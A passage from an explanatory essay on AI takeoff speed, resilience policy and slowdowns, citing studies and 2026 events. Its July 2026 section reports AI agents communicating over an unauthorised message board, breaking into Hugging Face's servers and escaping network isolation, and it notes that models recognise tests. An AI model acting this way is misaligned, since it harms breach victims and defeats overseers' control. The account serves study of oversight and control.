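Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to check how well a country could handle a particular AI risk. Applied to the drone swarm, their three groups of indicators might look like this:

- **Vulnerability:** conditions that make harm worse, such as a grid that relies on a few large substations
- **Coping capacity:** resources for the immediate aftermath, such as repair crews and backup generators
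- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures, such as security standards for substations and training for engineers

Gandhi and colleagues developed indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, then tried them on Australia using public data. They found several possible improvements, including larger stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and better cybersecurity in government.

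The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a score. The trial couldn't establish whether Australia was ready overall, because nobody has defined an adequate level of readiness. Many of the available figures were international rankings, and a country can rank first without being safe. Gandhi and colleagues also warn that some data were out of date and that the indicators are hard to weight.

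*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company's decisions about AI agents affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures. A company that sold AI for controlling delivery drones would increase vulnerability if a whole city came to depend on one system. It could improve coping capacity by letting operators ground every drone at once, and adaptive capacity by publishing reports of its accidents so that competitors could learn from them.

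Simons and colleagues tried this version on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents show what a company has promised, but they are weak evidence of what happens when something goes wrong. The extension still fills a gap, because most safety ratings cover the companies that train the leading models, while many other firms decide how much freedom an AI agent gets in practice.

### Building the protection first

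Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, arguing that even if people can't prevent an invention, they may be able to change the order in which inventions arrive. Post-quantum cryptography, for example, happened to be ready before AI became good at codebreaking.

Speeding up all research equally can leave a society exposed to a new weapon for longer. Suppose scientists would have invented a defence against drone swarms a year before the swarms themselves, and installing it takes 18 months. The society would then be exposed for six months. If AI makes all research ten times faster, the defence comes only 1.2 months before the swarms, but installation still takes 18 months, so exposure grows to almost 17 months. To keep exposure at six months, governments would have to bring the defence forward by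 about another 11 months or install it much faster.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Software that helps an interceptor drone chase and hit another drone could also help an attacker hit a moving car. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that research meant for defence can help attackers more than defenders. It cites a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

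Companies have weak incentives to invest in protection. A power company that protects its substations, for example, pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the homes and businesses that depend on them. Governments can strengthen these incentives by offering tax credits, promising in advance to buy a protective product, or making companies liable for damage they could have prevented.

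Funding for AI resilience is growing from a low base. Britain's AISI has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, though the share for resilience is unclear. By comparison, the companies behind Stargate, an American data centre project, have pledged $500 billion over four years.

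The best investments help defenders far more than attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. An attacker gains very little from a safer program. Stockpiles, backup power and air filters also favor defenders, and societies can invest in them without having to guess correctly which weapon will arrive first.

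### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main protection against catastrophic risks from AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A persuasive email, for example, could be honest marketing or part of a fraud, so they prefer to rely on email filters and other defences outside the model. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on similar systems with similar flaws.

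Long-term restrictions on AI would be difficult to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Restricting AI would be harder, because copying a downloaded model is much easier than enriching uranium.

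Some people think it is already too late for restriction, at least for hacking. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model for hacking, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so restricting those models still gave defenders some time.

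The case for restriction is strongest where defence is slow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that can stop one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

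The response-time model suggests that releasing an AI model early helps some defenders and hurts others. Releasing it six months earlier shortens the buffer by six months, so it helps defenders only if they use the model to save more than six months. In the drone example, noticing the threat and designing a defense take five months together. Even if early release made both instant, the substations would be exposed for longer unless installation also became faster. A browser company has more to gain because its updates reach most users within days.

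Developers can avoid part of this conflict by releasing a model to trusted defenders first. Anthropic did this with Glasswing. In August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, said it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be long enough to repair a browser, but a hospital could need longer just to find out which machines are vulnerable, and Z.ai can't take the weights back once it publishes them.

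For most technologies, temporary restriction followed by wide access seems better than either extreme, provided that defenders use the extra time. Mirror bacteria are an exception that calls for a permanent ban, because defences against them would work only locally.

### What governments have done so far

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois's audit rule.

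| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the others, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

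New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Damage to the developer's reputation may be a better deterrent than the fine.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

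These measures mostly help governments notice problems. Reporting an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days saves 12 days, which is very little in a response that takes 23 months. Audits could give earlier warning if they revealed a dangerous capability before release. But none of these laws or promises would install physical defenses, such as nets at substations. Coverage also has gaps. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk left out open models.

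Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that efforts to build resilience to AI were "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence about how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Many of these measures are worth trying because they have often helped in the fields they come from, such as disaster relief and public health, but governments should measure the results before relying on them.

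### Deciding in advance

Governments can save time by agreeing beforehand on what will make them act. Stock exchanges already do this. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, without any debate about whether the fall is serious enough. Regulators added further limits after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

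*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that escape human control. If the cause is an accident, such as trading programs that react to one another too quickly, automatic circuit-breakers can disconnect them. An AI that deliberately resists needs a different response, because it can adapt to a fixed rule. Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, from isolating the system to shutting down power supplies, with people authorising each one.

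For a new weapon, a trigger would start work instead of stopping it. A government might decide to automatically release money to protect substations once an AI passes a test. The test should be a relatively easy task, such as guiding a few drones through a simulation, because waiting until an AI can guide a swarm through a test course without radio signals would be too late. Design and installation take 21 months, and the buffer may be only 6.5 months, so work would have to begin 14.5 months before any AI could guide the swarm.

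Early triggers will cause some false alarms, but protection can be worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely. For example, spending $1 billion to prevent $50 billion of damage is worth it whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. Triggers that rely on tests can also fail to go off, because an AI might perform differently outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

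Officials could also arrange funding, permits and contracts in advance. If these steps account for six of the 18 months of deployment, completing them early would cut exposure in the drone example from 11 months to five. Emergency powers need more care, because a leader could use them to take over the government. Legislatures can limit that danger by giving the powers a narrow purpose and an expiry date.

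Some decisions shouldn't be made faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a very different and much riskier choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes this as a warning about accelerated technological change. Preparing routine work in advance would leave officials more time for decisions like these.

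AI could help societies use the time that a slow takeoff gives them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments build and test AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before the fastest period of change begins. An agency could spend a year comparing an AI's forecasts with those of its own staff, so that officials learn which questions the AI tends to get wrong before they have to use it in an emergency.

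The opposite danger is that officials come to depend on AI too much. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this could happen without anybody intending harm. Each time an AI seems more efficient than a person, an institution lets it make another decision, until people can no longer check its work and need other AI systems to do so. A rule that a named official must approve certain decisions would help only if that official had enough time and knowledge to say no.

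For now, slow adoption may be the bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 applications that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is sensible when a mistake could send someone to prison, but an agency that takes ten years to approve an AI adviser won't have one when it has six months to respond to a new technology.

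## Whether a slower takeoff is safer

A takeoff that lasts years gives societies more time to adapt than one that lasts weeks, but it also gives people more time to misuse new technologies and to hand important decisions to AI. The slower takeoff is safer only if the benefit of adapting outweighs these added risks.

### What the extra time buys

The main advantage of a slow takeoff is that serious mistakes can show up in AI systems too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. When staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. In a fast takeoff, the first model to fail like this might already be able to stop anyone from switching it off.

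Developers can also use each model to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This works best when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because an older model may not recognise what is wrong with a far more capable one.

A slower takeoff also helps governments, which usually write rules in response to problems they have already seen. And no one is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage if several rivals are only slightly behind.

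Small steps are safer only if people learn from them. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten steps, and the first has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| How the risk changes | Chance of catastrophe over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Each step is 20% less risky than the last, because developers learn | 9% |
| Every step is equally risky | 18% |
| Each step is 20% riskier than the last, because competition erodes caution | 42% |

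If a single leap over the same distance had an 18% chance of catastrophe, small steps would be much safer in the first case and much riskier in the third.

### The safest quadrant

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was a slow takeoff that starts soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two writers could make for this view, although they work outside OpenAI and are not fully convinced.

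People who favor starting a slow takeoff soon agree that one that starts late would be even better, but they argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. More companies will join the race, which makes it harder to agree on safety measures. The world may also build up a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could use for training but don't. If they suddenly used it all, AI could improve in one large jump.

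Davidson's simplest calculation can show how a pause might backfire. In it, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and takeoff lasts eight years. Suppose half of that growth comes from better algorithms and half from more chips, and everyone stops training larger models for two years just before takeoff. Algorithms stop improving, but factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated chips to increase effective compute immediately by half an order of magnitude, which would normally take a year. The pause therefore delays takeoff by two years but shortens it from eight years to seven.

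That trade is worthwhile only if a year during takeoff is less than twice as valuable as a year before it. Researchers can learn more about powerful AI once they can experiment on it, and one commenter on the post guesses that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If that guess is right, the pause in this example would be a serious mistake.

Moving quickly uses up spare chips, but it also persuades investors to pay for more, which weakens the argument. Companies have invested so heavily in recent years largely because AI kept improving. If progress had been slower, they would probably have invested less, and there would now be fewer chips to cause a jump.

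The prediction about coordination has held up better. When the post appeared, the leading developers were a handful of Western companies. By late 2026, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. But this also means much of the opportunity for coordination described in the post has already passed, which weakens the case for hurrying now.

### What can go wrong in the extra years

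In a slow takeoff, many governments, companies and criminals may get dangerous tools before anyone can reliably stop them from being used. The table uses invented figures to compare a two-year takeoff that has a 30% chance of ending in an AI takeover with a ten-year takeoff that has a 10% chance. It then adds a yearly risk of catastrophe from other technologies, which is also invented.

| Yearly risk from other technologies | Total risk, two-year takeoff | Total risk, ten-year takeoff |
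|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 19% |
| 3% | 34% | 34% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% |

The longer takeoff is safer only if the yearly risk from other technologies is below about 3%. This assumes that the risk depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it depended on how many weapons people invented, a two-year takeoff that produced the same weapons wouldn't avoid it, and would leave less time to build defences.

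A slower takeoff also gives competition more time to make companies less cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on new models, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is mildly encouraging, because a leading company slowed down while its closest rival kept going. But a company gives up far less by delaying a few weeks than by delaying six months. Warnings also become easier to dismiss with each release that causes no disaster.

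Some early decisions about AI are hard to undo. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares them to the choice of railway track width. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between rival systems by setting a standard for the future. Publishing a model's weights, or training it to follow a government's political rules, could have similarly lasting effects. A slow takeoff includes many such choices, and people have to make the early ones before they know much about what AI will become. Once hospitals and armies depend on AI, switching it off may do more immediate harm than leaving a known fault in place.

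### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of society without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

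If AI did most of the work, that connection would weaken in several places at once:

- **Economy:** less money would go to workers, so companies would have less reason to make what they want.
- **State:** a government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now.
- **Culture:** ideas that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

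This can happen even if no AI seeks power. A company that has people make its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. People might not feel poorer as it happens. Suppose people control 95% of all spending and AI systems control the rest. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 30%, after 20 years people spend 80% more than before but control only 15% of the total.

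Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. A state could share out the profits from AI, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI follow its designer's intentions is not enough to prevent the decline, and that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

Institutions may survive longer than expected after the original reason for them weakens. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, and retired people have a lot of political influence although they no longer work. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among people the state needs, so neither example shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

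The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of regaining influence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have given up their authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of delegations that often make sense individually, and adds that humanity has no central authority to set its goals.

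Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would need careful interpretation, because following an AI's advice can be reasonable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes such deference from disempowerment. It warns that teams of people and AI could produce work that departs from human values but still outcompetes the alternatives because it is cheaper or better.

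### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks this smooth decline is unlikely because people would fight back. Gradual scenarios describe many ways one loss of influence could cause another, but almost no ways it could provoke resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on the use of AI.

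Resistance could begin even before AI becomes very powerful. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of far stronger AI are powerful enough to change its development. People who believe a prediction that AI will take over might then respond in ways that prevent it. Countries would probably also react differently from one another, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

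Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI-assisted police and surveillance to make it much harder. A general strike also loses force as AI does more of a country's work, since it can stop 90% of that work when AI does 10%, but only 10% when AI does 90%. People therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the loss of influence is hardest to see and their incomes may still be rising.

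Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that the decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The critique is a good reason to doubt that people would stay passive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to win. A violent revolt during a takeoff could also be very dangerous, especially if both sides had new weapons.

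### A warning in July 2026

The case for a slow takeoff assumes that people respond to warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is a test of that assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

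| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to a related fault without understanding its wider significance |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
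| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and tightened its rules |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent reaches the internet |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and admits early signs should have led to a faster response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observations in May and the investigation in July. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

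OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during testing or training by trial and error. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

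OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of both the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for either reason alone. OpenAI added the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use after assessing the model on 7 August.

The second pause had a separate cause. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a gap in the network controls to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models while it fixed the gap. The pause ended on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

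The September escape is the best test of the earlier repairs, and the results were mixed. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, whereas in July the company took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

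Governments responded more slowly. California's attorney general began investigating after the attack, which the state called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state sued OpenAI almost four months after the company's disclosure. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

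California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, about half the value of the computing credits METR used in its investigation. A court could count violations differently. California also wants the court to order changes, which could matter far more than the penalties.

Other political responses are harder to trace to this warning. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August, but *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, links their efforts to incidents at several companies. California's frontier AI law had already been in force since January.

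This was also an unusually easy warning to act on. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private. A gradual loss of influence would have no single victim to report it. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents like the breach systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. That would help with failures of this kind, but it wouldn't reveal that a society was delegating too much to AI that worked as intended.

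### A slow takeoff is not a deliberate slowdown

Whether a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one is a separate question from whether deliberately slowing AI down would help. The length of a takeoff depends largely on technology and economics, and a deliberate slowdown can delay a takeoff without making it longer.

Someone who thinks slow takeoffs are safer could therefore still oppose a pause, because unused chips might make the later takeoff faster. Someone who expects a fast takeoff whatever happens could want a pause because they see the time before takeoff as the only time to prepare.

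| Type of slowdown | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| One company pauses training | It can repair its own systems, but takeoff lasts about as long as before |
| Everyone pauses training before takeoff while factories keep making chips | Takeoff starts later and may be faster |
| Everyone pauses both training and chip production before takeoff | Takeoff starts later and lasts about as long as before |
| Everyone slows both down during takeoff | Takeoff lasts longer |

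OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were of the first type. They made sense because the company had particular faults to fix, but we can learn little from them about a worldwide pause, since other developers kept working and most of OpenAI's own chips stayed in use.

One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers whether AI companies should speed up by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff will be fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has no chance of survival if companies speed up and a 1% chance if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is easier, so speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they don't.

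With these numbers, speeding up is better as long as the second world has more than about a 2% chance of being real. The result comes almost entirely from assuming that extra caution barely helps in the first world and is very harmful in the second. Someone who thought extra years of research could make hard alignment problems solvable would choose different numbers and might reach the opposite conclusion.

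Controlling chips would remove much of the conflict between the two goals. Another commenter argues that chip factories are easier to coordinate than software because they rely on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A few of those countries could slow everyone down without leaving a large stock of unused chips. But they would have to give up valuable sales, and better algorithms could still speed up AI on existing chips.

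A coordinated slowdown during takeoff that covers both chips and training has the best chance of making the transition safer. It would add time when researchers have powerful systems to study and governments can see what they need to regulate. An early pause on training alone is much less likely to help, unless people use it to prepare for the faster progress that could follow.
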